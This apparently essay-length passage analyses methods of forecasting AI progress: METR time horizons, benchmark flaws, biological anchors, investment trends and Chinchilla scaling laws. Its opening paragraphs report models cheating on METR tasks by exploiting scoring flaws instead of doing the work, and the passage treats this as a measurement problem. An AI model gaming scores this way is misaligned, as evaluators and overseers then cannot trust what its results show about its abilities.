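Cheating makes capability trends more misleading. A model sometimes passes a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work, and METR's reviewers check for this by hand. In June, METR (2026) published three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, each based on a different way of scoring such attempts.

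| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The lowest and highest estimates are 4.6 doublings apart, or about 20 months of progress at METR's doubling time since 2023. The entire difference comes from the choice of scoring rule. METR considered none of the three numbers robust and instead judged the model using other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a reasonable way to assess one model, but a forecaster can't then cite the assessment as evidence that the trend continued.

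METR's remedy is to add harder tasks, as it did in November in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The new suite includes tasks that would take people far longer and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Harder tasks raise the limit on what METR can measure, but each new suite also changes the scale.

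Costa's comparison of the two earlier suites suggests that each doubling on the old suite corresponds to a 2.3-fold rise on the new one. Progress would then look about 20 per cent faster on the new suite even with the same models. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 when it changed suites. Dividing 165 by Costa's slope of 1.206 gives 137 days, so stretching of the scale would account for most of the drop. Both calculations use METR's results, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Costa's interval for the slope, 1.02 to 1.39, only just excludes 1, which would mean no stretching. He had seven models measured on both suites, and estimates that reliably detecting a stretch of 10 per cent would take about 31.

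Costa set out to forecast AI milestones and ended up auditing the public records such a forecast would need. Of the 62 AI systems in his sample, only seven had both an estimate of training computation and a METR time horizon. The computation estimate was missing for 19 of the 27 closed models, including every one released in 2026, and none of the 35 models with downloadable weights had a METR horizon. METR also supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results in his record. Those 52 results share tasks and methods, so they could share errors and don't amount to 52 separate confirmations.

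Costa's audit is a single-author preprint, and he says his sample is not a census. He chose many of the systems to connect computing power with capability, so METR's large share is weak evidence about AI research as a whole. The evidence for gaps in the record is stronger. No statistical method can recover the relation between computing power and time horizons from closed models whose developers don't disclose the computing power.

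Faulty benchmark questions can also distort a trend. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed. It found that at least 59 per cent had tests that rejected correct solutions. The full benchmark has 500 problems, so the tests for at least 82 of them, or 16 per cent, could reject a correct solution. A model that solved every problem correctly might then score only 84 per cent, and progress would appear to stall there. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises scores.

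FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had a similar issue. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a corrected version that addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems. A trend line that joins scores from before and after such a correction combines results from two different tests.

### Higher scores without more useful work

By 2018, language models beat people on a reading comprehension benchmark but were still useless for most tasks, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*. METR's tasks are closer to real work than a reading test, but they are tidier than most jobs. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* cites differences that METR's own paper lists, including automatic scoring, no other people or agents to deal with, few limits on resources and little penalty for mistakes. Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost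 no evidence about whether AI will replace workers.

METR has measured some of the difference between performance on benchmarks and performance on real work. The agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged the work as a whole instead of running an automatic test. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that human maintainers rejected half of the code changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, citing poor quality and broken conventions.

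A gap between tests and real work would harm a forecast much more if it were growing. A constant gap would do little harm because it would shift the predicted date without changing the slope of the trend, as a constant error in task times would. There is now some evidence from inside AI companies on whether the gap is growing.

OpenAI has estimated how often its agents complete research tasks for its staff without help. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates for March and October 2026 on tasks of two lengths. Fitting METR's type of curve to each month's two rates, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the midpoints of the task lengths, gives a rough time horizon for that month.

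| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | |
| Implied 50 per cent horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| Implied 80 per cent horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

Measured at a 50 per cent success rate, agents' progress on OpenAI's own work was only a little slower than METR's recent trend, but at 80 per cent there was almost no progress. The agents got much better at long tasks, but the curve of success against task length also became flatter, which suggests that they still fail many short ones. Success rates also varied a lot by type of work, with 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing software to run finished models.

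The 80 per cent figures are uncertain because they extend the curve to tasks much shorter than those in the data. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news article, reports OpenAI's warning that staff may also have given the agents different work as the models improved. If researchers gave them harder tasks in October, the agents improved by more than the table shows.

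In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses the same kind of company data to argue that the gap is large and widening. After adjusting upward for unclear tasks and broken tools, he puts the 80 per cent horizon at about nine minutes inside Google and 16 inside OpenAI. Estimates converted from the ECI to METR's scale are 41 times higher for Google and 33 times higher for OpenAI.

Much of this gap comes from how people time the work. METR times skilled people who are new to a task, and Naam says an expert who knows the area may be up to ten times faster. A job that METR rates at ten hours could take an OpenAI researcher one hour. After correcting for the full factor of ten, benchmark-based estimates are still three to four times too high. Naam's claim about growth matters more for forecasting, but the table supports it only at the stricter success rate. Kwa and colleagues found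 nearly equal doubling times at 50 and 80 per cent success on METR's tasks. A forecaster who wants to know when companies can leave agents unsupervised shouldn't assume that the same holds in an office.

High benchmark scores can also overstate how well models do open-ended work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on actual tasks from Epoch AI, including the two models with the highest scores on Epoch AI's own index. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. In METR's November tests, models had to design new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

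METR has also tried to measure AI's usefulness in money, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an AI and a person achieve the same improvement. METR tested this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where human contributors spend roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain in speed. It gave six models up to $10,000 per run, and their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, improved the speed by about 1 and 1.5 per cent. They were worth using on small budgets, but above the horizon a human achieved more for the same money.

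An increase in useful output may not produce a matching increase in the results that depend on it. MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang had found that AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent, while software releases rose by 30 per cent and downloads didn't rise correspondingly. Besides writing the code, someone still has to decide what to build, check it and find users. A forecaster who used lines of code as the measure would have predicted far more new software than appeared.

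A trend can also understate progress, because a small rise in a score can make a model far more useful. Suppose a job has 20 steps and fails if any step goes wrong. An agent that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time completes the job 36 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, it completes the job 82 per cent of the time. On a benchmark of single steps, this improvement would be a four-point rise near the top of the scale, which is easy to mistake for saturation. Ge and colleagues cite work by Sinha and others showing that shrinking gains in single-step accuracy can still produce exponential growth in the length of tasks a model completes.

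### Sudden jumps

AI Impacts searched the records of nearly forty technological trends for sudden jumps in its *Discontinuous progress investigation*. The trends included the height of buildings, the speed of crossing the Atlantic and the power of explosives. It measured each jump by the number of years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate. If a record had been rising by 2 units a year and a new entry beat the expected value by 30 units, the jump was worth 15 years.

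AI Impacts found ten events that each clearly amounted to more than a century of progress, and 53 others that were smaller or less certain. The ten include the first nuclear weapons, the first transatlantic telegraph cable and a ceramic that became superconducting at a far higher temperature than earlier materials. Each of these three relied on a physical process or material different from those used before. The trend in the performance of chemical explosives contained no information about nuclear fission, but some physicists knew several years before 1945 that a fission bomb might be possible.

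These counts don't give the odds of a jump in AI. AI Impacts chose many of the trends because somebody had suspected a jump in them, so jumps are probably more common in its sample than in technology generally. Its two best-known AI cases were also fairly smooth. The ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018 contained no jump as large as ten years of progress at the previous rate. Error rates in image recognition didn't jump that much either in 2012, when AlexNet, the neural network that started the deep-learning boom, won a major contest, but AI Impacts had only two earlier years of those results to extrapolate from.

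A test that a model can only pass or fail makes progress look more sudden than it is, as a more recent case shows. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, spent five months building a simulated company network for its hardest hacking test, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every attempt, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. An attack has many steps, and as in the 20-step job, steady improvement on each can turn almost certain failure into likely success within a few releases. The Institute's forecast was still wrong, and a defender who relied on it would have been unprepared whether the progress was sudden or steady.

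It can also be hard to distinguish a jump from a lasting change of pace. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes a November 2026 investigation in which METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the public models' scores alone could also be explained by a single jump with Claude Mythos, followed by growth at the old rate. He thinks the unreleased models METR examined rule this out.

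The difference between a one-time jump and a faster trend matters more with every year of the forecast. If scores had been rising 14 points a year, a one-time jump of 10 points would bring the total rise after two years to 38 points, while growth at 1.9 times the old rate would bring it to 53. People outside the company had no access to the scores that Mowshowitz considers decisive.

In 2021, AI risk researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether AI progress would stay smooth. Christiano expected that before any transformative system, there would be a slightly worse one that was already valuable, because many well-funded groups would be competing for the profits. Trend lines should then give plenty of warning. Yudkowsky replied that people find smooth trends by picking the right graph in hindsight. Language models' error had fallen steadily for years, but nobody could use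 that trend to predict which abilities would appear next. He also pointed to thresholds in physics. A nuclear reactor changes little as its builders add uranium, until each fission triggers more than one other on average and the reaction grows by itself.

Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding a bet because they made similar predictions for the next few years. They eventually gave odds on whether an AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8 per cent and Yudkowsky put it above 16 per cent. Christiano also gave less than a 4 per cent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, which under his rule would usually be the sixth.

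In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a system that had solved the first five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. Yudkowsky and Christiano had both thought a gold medal unlikely, but Yudkowsky had given it at least twice the probability that Christiano had. If those odds fairly represented their views, someone who had thought the two views equally likely should now give Yudkowsky's a probability of about two-thirds, a real but modest increase.

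The 2025 gold medal is weaker evidence about whether progress is smooth. In July 2024, Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points, one short of gold, although they took up to three days on some problems and people had to translate the questions into formal language for them. A forecaster who saw that score would have expected gold in 2025 without assuming any jump. Christiano's 2021 odds were too low, but the medal could have come from either a smooth trend that he underestimated or a sudden leap.

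## Can spending and computing power date a future capability?

Forecasters can also use spending and computing power to estimate when AI will gain a given ability. They estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI with that ability, project how much computation a developer will be able to afford each year, and find the first year when a developer could afford enough. Forecasters can use this method even when no system has the ability yet and there are no past scores to extrapolate.

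Hans Moravec used computing power to forecast human-level AI in his book *Mind Children* (1988). He extrapolated from the retina, the part of the brain whose computations he understood best, to estimate that a whole brain performs about 10^13 operations per second. The trend in computer speed pointed to supercomputers that fast by about 2010, so he forecast human-level AI for about then. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, credits him with nearly getting the hardware right, since supercomputers had reached that speed by 2008, but human-level AI didn't arrive with them. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Moravec had already moved his date to 2040 in 1999. His calculation left out the work of finding the right program, which a computer as fast as a brain still needs.

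### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, circulated her *Draft report on AI timelines*, usually known as Biological Anchors. It forecasts transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Its estimates include the computation needed to train such a system. According to Epoch AI's guide to the report, Cotra treated computation as the key bottleneck, which let her replace a vague question about AI with a measurable one about FLOP, or single arithmetic operations.

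The blogger Scott Alexander goes through Cotra's steps in *Biological Anchors* (2022). The first is to estimate how much computation the brain does. Cotra's colleague Joe Carlsmith had put it at 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. A brain has about 10^15 synapses, each passes on roughly one signal a second, and each signal counts as about one FLOP, so 10^15 FLOP per second is a reasonable middle value. Cotra assumed that human engineers would do ten times worse than evolution, so she used 10^16.

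The second step is training. A neural network that performs 10^16 FLOP per second would have about 10^15 adjustable parameters, ten thousand times as many as GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020. From scaling laws, Cotra estimated that training it would take at least 10^30 FLOP. The total also depends on how long the network must wait to find out whether it did well. A gambler at a slot machine learns the result in a second, but the founder of a company may wait ten years. Cotra considered waits of minutes, hours and years, which she called horizons, and each step up multiplies the training cost by a thousand. (These are not the same as METR's time horizons.)

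She added three estimates that use biology differently. One is the computation a brain performs during childhood and adolescence, which is 10^24 FLOP if it runs at 10^15 FLOP per second for about a billion seconds. For evolution, she multiplied 10^20 animals by 10^5 FLOP per second each and by the 10^16 seconds since animals first had neurons, which gives 10^41 FLOP. For the genome estimate, she treated human DNA as a network with 750 million parameters and a long horizon.

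| Anchor | Training computation in FLOP, with 2020 algorithms | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^24 | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, feedback within minutes | 10^30 | 20% |
| Brain-sized network, feedback within hours | 10^33 | 30% |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, feedback within years | 10^36 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |

The weights add up to 90 per cent, which leaves 10 per cent for none of the six.

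The last step is to convert computation into cost. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP, so a training run of 10^33 FLOP would have cost $10^16, or ten quadrillion dollars. Cotra expected three trends to make such a run affordable. The price of computation would halve every 2.5 years. Every two to three years, algorithmic progress would halve the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion by 2025 and then double every two years.

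If the price and the requirement both halve every 2.5 years, each halves eight times by 2040. Together they cut the cost by a factor of 65,536, to about $150 billion. A budget of $1 billion in 2025 that doubles every two years reaches $180 billion in 2040, so on these round numbers the budget becomes large enough to cover the cost at about that date. The full report, published later, put a wide range around every anchor and gave a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100.

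Alexander tested how much the result depends on the inputs. He shifted weight towards the lifetime anchor, cut the most anyone would spend from 1 per cent of national output to 0.1 per cent, lowered economic growth, slowed the fall in computing prices and sped up algorithmic progress. The median moved only to about 2065, partly because these changes offset one another. Faster algorithms bring the date forward, while tighter budgets and more expensive chips push it back. Changing one input at a time would have been a harsher test.

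### Two later versions

In 2023 Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy, added a feedback loop in which AI systems that can do some AI research speed up the work on their successors. His report for Open Philanthropy uses a single quantity, effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the software. One FLOP with 2025 software might be worth ten with 2020 software, for example. The finish line, as he defines it in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, is AI that can readily do every cognitive task as well as a human professional. Davidson put the requirement at about 10^36 FLOP with 2022 algorithms, and assumed that a system able to do a fifth of the tasks, weighted by economic value, would need ten thousand times less. If effective compute grew 2.5-fold a year, crossing that gap would take ten years. In his model it takes about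 three, because the AI systems contribute research and investors pour in money once they see what is coming. The extension moved the median from 2053 to 2043, according to Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*

Epoch AI's Direct Approach, also from 2023, estimates training requirements from a model's writing instead of from the brain. It measures how much text an ideal judge would need to tell the model's writing from a human's. A scaling law predicts how much evidence each word gives the judge, on average, for a model trained with a given amount of computation. Suppose each word adds 0.01 to the natural logarithm of the odds that the judge is right. Going from even odds to 20 to 1 takes ln 20, or about 3.0, so the judge needs about 300 words. If more training cuts the evidence per word to 0.001, the judge needs about 3,000 words, the length of a short scientific paper. A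 model whose papers nobody can tell from a scientist's can presumably do the thinking that goes into them. The computation needed to train that model is therefore an upper limit on the computation needed for this ability, since there may be an easier way to achieve it. An early sketch of this argument put the limit at about 10^40 FLOP and the most likely requirement between 10^30 and 10^35.

The Direct Approach has the advantage of starting from measurements of real language models. But it extends the scaling law far beyond the largest model ever trained, and much of the work behind a paper, such as failed experiments, never appears in its text. The approach's most likely range also spans a factor of 100,000.

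### Does the estimate give a date or only a limit?

Yudkowsky objected to all forecasts of this kind. He argued that the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power is available, how fast knowledge of algorithms grows, and how much computing power the AI would need at each level of knowledge. Only the first has a reliable graph, and missing any one of them is enough to ruin the forecast. He illustrated this with a joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the Earth drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could use it to date the end of the world without knowing today's minimum.

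He also thought the brain a poor guide to the missing number. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, so a brain must do in parallel much of what a chip can do in sequence, and it uses about half a million times the minimum energy that physics requires. A good enough design could therefore match a brain with far less computation. On this view, Cotra's anchors describe the computation needed for a method that the first builders of human-level AI may never use.

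Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, replied that the report doesn't assume anyone will use the brute-force method. If that method becomes affordable in a certain year, somebody will probably have succeeded by then, either with it or with a cheaper one. The estimate is therefore a rough upper limit on the date. Cotra had made the same argument in the report, but she also expected delays from other obstacles, such as a lack of suitable training data or slow safety testing, so she treated her median as a rough central estimate.

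The reply holds only if brute force would eventually work. Yudkowsky doubted that it would, and expected the GPT design to level off not far above GPT-3 even if scaled up to the size Cotra had calculated. Karnofsky thought something close to that design was a strong contender to succeed. Language models descended from GPT-3 have since improved far beyond it, which favours Karnofsky. But developers have also added reasoning training, so this progress doesn't exactly test what the two men disagreed about.

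Even if Karnofsky is right, an upper limit is much less useful than a date. Human-level AI in 2028 and in 2050 would both fit a limit of 2052, so the report is little help to someone deciding whether to prepare for 2030.

Yudkowsky was also suspicious of the date. Charles Platt had half-jokingly proposed a law that every AI forecast puts success thirty years away, and the estimate in Cotra's 2020 report was almost exactly that. Yudkowsky suspected that her adjustable inputs had left room for a comfortable answer. Karnofsky pointed out that people who had studied the report gave median estimates ranging from under 15 years to his own 40. That range answers the charge that the method always gives thirty years, but it also shows how much the final date depended on the reader.

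Superforecasters, people with top records in past forecasting tournaments, also departed from Cotra's model when forecasting transformative AI. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares her assumptions with those of superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Putting their forecasts of prices and spending into her model gives about a 35 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2070. When the organisers asked for the chance directly, the median superforecaster said 3.75 per cent. Either they thought the computing requirement was far higher than Cotra did, or they didn't believe that computation was the obstacle.

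### How the assumptions compare with the record

Human-level AI hasn't arrived, so the forecast date is still untested. When Alexander writes that a median in the 2050s no longer seems plausible, he is comparing one forecast with newer ones. Cotra herself had moved to 2040 by 2022. The growth rate of the inputs can be checked, and John Crox did so in 2025 with data Epoch AI had collected since the report.

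The table shows annual growth factors. The first column follows from Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025, with a halving time of 2.5 years for algorithms. The second gives Epoch AI's figures as Alexander reports them.

| | Cotra's assumptions | Epoch AI's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Physical computation in the largest training run | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Effective compute (the product) | 2.5 | 10.7 |

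Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson expected 3.6-fold growth in effective compute. This looks like a mistake, because 3.6 is Epoch AI's figure for physical computation alone. Crox gives 2.5-fold for Davidson's original model, which matches the product of Cotra's assumptions, and compares this with roughly 12-fold from a slightly different selection of Epoch AI's data.

The difference in growth rates matters a great deal because the gap to human-level AI is so large. GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP to train, and Alexander estimates that human-level AI would take about 10^12 times as much. If growth is constant, the number of years needed to close that gap is 12 divided by the base-10 logarithm of the annual growth factor.

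| Assumption | Growth per year | Years to cross | Date, counting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumptions | 2.5 | 30 | 2050 |
| The figure Alexander attributes to Cotra and Davidson | 3.6 | 21.6 | 2042 |
| Cotra's hardware trend with Epoch AI's algorithmic progress | 5.6 | 16 | 2036 |
| Epoch AI's figures | 10.7 | 11.7 | 2032 |

Correcting only the estimate of algorithmic progress brings the date forward by about 14 years. Cotra's figure for physical computation is less clearly wrong. She expected spending on the largest training run to rise from a few million dollars to $1 billion by 2025, much faster than the rate in the table, and Alexander judges that she and Davidson came close on both spending and prices. On hardware, they mainly missed that companies would also train for longer.

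Faster growth also makes the choice of anchor matter less. An anchor that is a thousand times too high delays the forecast by seven and a half years if growth is 2.5-fold a year, but by less than three years if it is 10.7-fold.

### Why the estimate of algorithmic progress was so low

Cotra warned readers that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends." Her main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained six image-recognition models dating from 2012 to 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the 2012 contest winner. The newest needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet had, so the computation required had halved about every 16 months. They found a similar pace in optimisation software, where the time needed to solve a standard set of problems on fixed hardware had halved every 13 months over 21 years. An older paper by Katja Grace covered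 six other fields, and Paul Christiano took its results to imply halving times of 13 to 36 months.

Cotra then chose a slower rate than her main source gave. She reasoned that researchers could aim directly at an image-recognition score but not at reducing the compute needed to train transformative AI, because nobody had trained such a system. She also thought progress might require separate advances in vision, language and movement. These arguments were sensible, but they moved her estimate in the wrong direction. With the unadjusted 16 months, effective compute grows 3.1-fold a year on her other assumptions and the crossing takes 24 years. Her adjustment therefore accounts for about six of the 14 years, and the rest comes from relying on image recognition.

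According to Alexander, later research found that the measured speed of algorithmic progress varies tenfold with the difficulty of the task. Matching AlexNet was an easy task for which researchers had already found most of the efficiency gains, while plenty remained for the most advanced language models. The blogger nostalgebraist had complained at the time that the forecast rested on one paper about image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argued more generally that the model was overconfident because it used single values rather than ranges for algorithmic progress and falling prices. Using ranges wouldn't have corrected the median, but it would have raised the probability of dates as early as today's typical forecast, which Cotra put at 10 per cent or less.

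Epoch AI's threefold figure is uncertain too, because it rests on limited data from different tests and can't fully separate better algorithms from better training data. If the companies with the best algorithms also train the largest models, a statistical fit will attribute some of the gain from their algorithms to computation and make algorithmic progress look too slow. It will look too fast if the best algorithms come from small laboratories. If the true rate were 2.0 instead of 3.0, the twelve orders of magnitude would take 14 years.

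Alexander concludes that correcting the growth rates would have produced a forecast that still looked good six years later, citing Crox, who updated Davidson's model and arrived at 2030. But Crox changed both the growth rates and the estimate of how much computation full automation of the economy requires. Using Epoch AI's growth rates moved the date for full automation from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also guessed that the AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5 per cent of AI research, which under Davidson's assumptions implies a requirement of about 2 × 10^32 FLOP instead of 10^36. That change alone moved the date to 2032, and both together moved it to late 2028. His 2030 is an average over more and less cautious scenarios. A good part of the improvement therefore depends on a new guess about the quantity that Yudkowsky said nobody knew, and Crox himself calls that change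 the more debatable one.

The anchors can at least be ruled out one at a time. Six years of 10.7-fold annual growth multiply GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP by 1.5 million, to about 10^29 in terms of 2020 algorithms. That is far past the lifetime anchor of 10^24, and transformative AI hasn't appeared. The next anchor, at 10^30, is about a year off. If effective compute passes it and transformative AI still hasn't appeared, the 20 per cent probability that Cotra gave it will have to move to the anchors that require more computation, making later dates more likely. The test will be rough, because AI companies have mostly stopped disclosing how much computation they use, as Costa's audit found.

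Yudkowsky's record is mixed. He expected human-level AI sooner than Cotra did, and opinion has since moved toward his view. But his reason was that researchers would probably find a new method before the current one succeeded. Alexander sees no such shift so far, only a bend in the trend around 2024, when models began to use more computation on each answer. Cotra's framework doesn't include that computation, so a forecast that counts only training can miss the resulting progress entirely.

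### What investment adds

Spending contributes to AI progress because it buys chips, and more chips allow larger training runs. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned about $725 billion in capital spending that year, 77 per cent more than in 2025. In its impact report for 2025, Epoch AI (2026) noted that AI companies were building single data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars, about as much as the companies earned in a year.

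Some of this money has paid for computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, about 65 per cent more than in the second. The newer chips are also more powerful, so the capacity it shipped doubled, to the equivalent of two million Nvidia H100s.

Total spending is a poor measure of training computation. Crox noted that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computation in 2024, while Epoch AI estimated that training GPT-4.5 cost only $400 million, about 6 per cent of that. The rest went on experiments, smaller models and answering users' questions. If a company raised that share to 12 per cent, it could double the size of its largest training run without spending more.

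Spending can't keep growing at its current rate either. At 77 per cent a year, the four companies would spend over $4 trillion in 2029, more than a tenth of the US economy. Crox expected the growth in training computation to be affordable only until about 2030, unless AI was by then visibly close to doing most work. If spending stopped growing while chips kept getting cheaper at Cotra's rate and algorithms kept improving threefold a year, effective compute would grow about fourfold a year. A tenfold gain would then take 20 months instead of 12, and probably longer, because researchers need computation for the experiments that improve algorithms.

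Forecasters can treat investment as a cause of growth in computation and use it to predict that growth. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts from investment and projects that the number of notable models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP will rise from 10 by 2026 to over 200 by 2030. It does not forecast what those models will be able to do. Forecasting capabilities requires an anchor or a scaling law, both of which add uncertainty.

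Companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI, which people also cite as a signal, but this doesn't show that they have good reason to expect very capable AI. A company can invest in something it expects to fail. Suppose its managers think a $100 billion data centre has a 10 per cent chance of leading to AI worth $2 trillion, and will otherwise be worth nothing. The expected return is $200 billion, so they build it even though they expect it to fail. Others may invest because they fear losing customers to a rival, or because selling today's models is profitable enough. Investors can also be right about a technology and wrong about its timing, as telecommunications companies were in the late 1990s when they laid far more fibre-optic cable than anyone would use for years.

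Investors' confidence may not be separate evidence, since many of them have seen the same trend lines as the forecasters. A forecast can therefore help to bring about the computing power it predicts, although it can't lower the amount that the capability requires. Davidson's model includes this feedback as a "wake-up" point, at which investors recognise what AI could earn and spending surges. If a widely read forecast led investors to double the budget for the largest training runs while effective compute was growing 10.7-fold a year, the extra money would bring the crossing date forward by about three and a half months. A forecaster who moves the date by years because investors seem confident is using the forecast as evidence for itself.

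## What can experiments on training methods predict?

Cotra had to guess how much computation human-level AI needs. Training experiments instead measure how much extra computation improves a model. Researchers train a series of small models with the same method, fit a curve to the results and use it to predict how well a much larger model will perform. This is the strongest technical evidence that AI forecasters have, and some of these predictions have been almost exactly right. But the curves are most reliable for predicting a model's error in predicting text, which few people need to forecast for its own sake.

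### A formula for a model's error

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. For each prediction, researchers take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. The average over many tokens is the model's loss, which is lower for better models. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69.

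Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and fitted this formula to their final losses:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss of a perfect predictor, which is above zero because nobody can be sure how a sentence will continue. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited training. Training takes about 6ND FLOP, so a developer with a fixed budget must choose between a larger model and more data. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow at the same rate. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same amount of computation as Gopher, an earlier model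 with four times as many parameters and far less data, and outperformed it on a wide range of tasks.

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) gives the best available constants: E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that because a and b are nearly equal, the best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes as compute budgets grow. With ten times the computation, the best model therefore has about 3.2 times as many parameters and trains on about 3.2 times as many tokens.

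| | Chinchilla | 10 times the computation | 100 times the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 221 billion | 700 billion |
| Tokens | 1.4 trillion | 4.4 trillion | 14 trillion |
| Training computation in FLOP | 5.9 × 10^23 | 5.9 × 10^24 | 5.9 × 10^25 |
| Loss of a perfect predictor | 1.8172 | 1.8172 | 1.8172 |
| Loss from limited size | 0.0815 | 0.0546 | 0.0366 |
| Loss from limited data | 0.0752 | 0.0493 | 0.0324 |
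| Predicted loss | 1.9739 | 1.9211 | 1.8862 |

Training with ten times Chinchilla's computation lowers the loss by less than 3 per cent. The geometric mean of the probability the model gives the right token rises from 13.9 to 14.6 per cent. The improvement looks much larger when measured against only the loss that training can remove, because it removes a third of that. These figures don't measure what the larger model could do that Chinchilla couldn't.

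Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI corrected the original constants after noticing that the confidence intervals were implausibly narrow. Intervals that narrow would have required over 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann and colleagues had probably done fewer than 500. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 240 of the results from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart, then refitted the formula. They found that the original fitting program had stopped before it reached the best values. The original paper had also rounded b from 0.2849 to 0.28, which was enough to skew its predictions.

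The correction substantially changes the formula's predictions. The original constants predict a loss of 1.92 for Chinchilla itself, but with the corrected constants, a model would need ten times as much computation to reach that loss. The estimate of E rose from 1.69 to 1.82, which is more than the corrected formula predicts the loss would fall with a thousandfold increase in computation. The original constants also implied that the best model has about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas the corrected ones imply about 20, the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues had used for Chinchilla. So even a formula fitted to hundreds of controlled experiments can be quite inaccurate when extrapolated.

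The formula also fits less well when developers depart from its recommended ratio of data to model size. They often train a small model on far more data than recommended, because small models are cheaper to run. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) found that such models keep learning, but more slowly than the scaling laws predict.

### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

The best-known success of a scaling law appears in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI trained small models with GPT-4's method, none using more than a ten-thousandth of its computation, and fitted a curve with the same shape as Chinchilla's but only one input:

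L = c + aC^b

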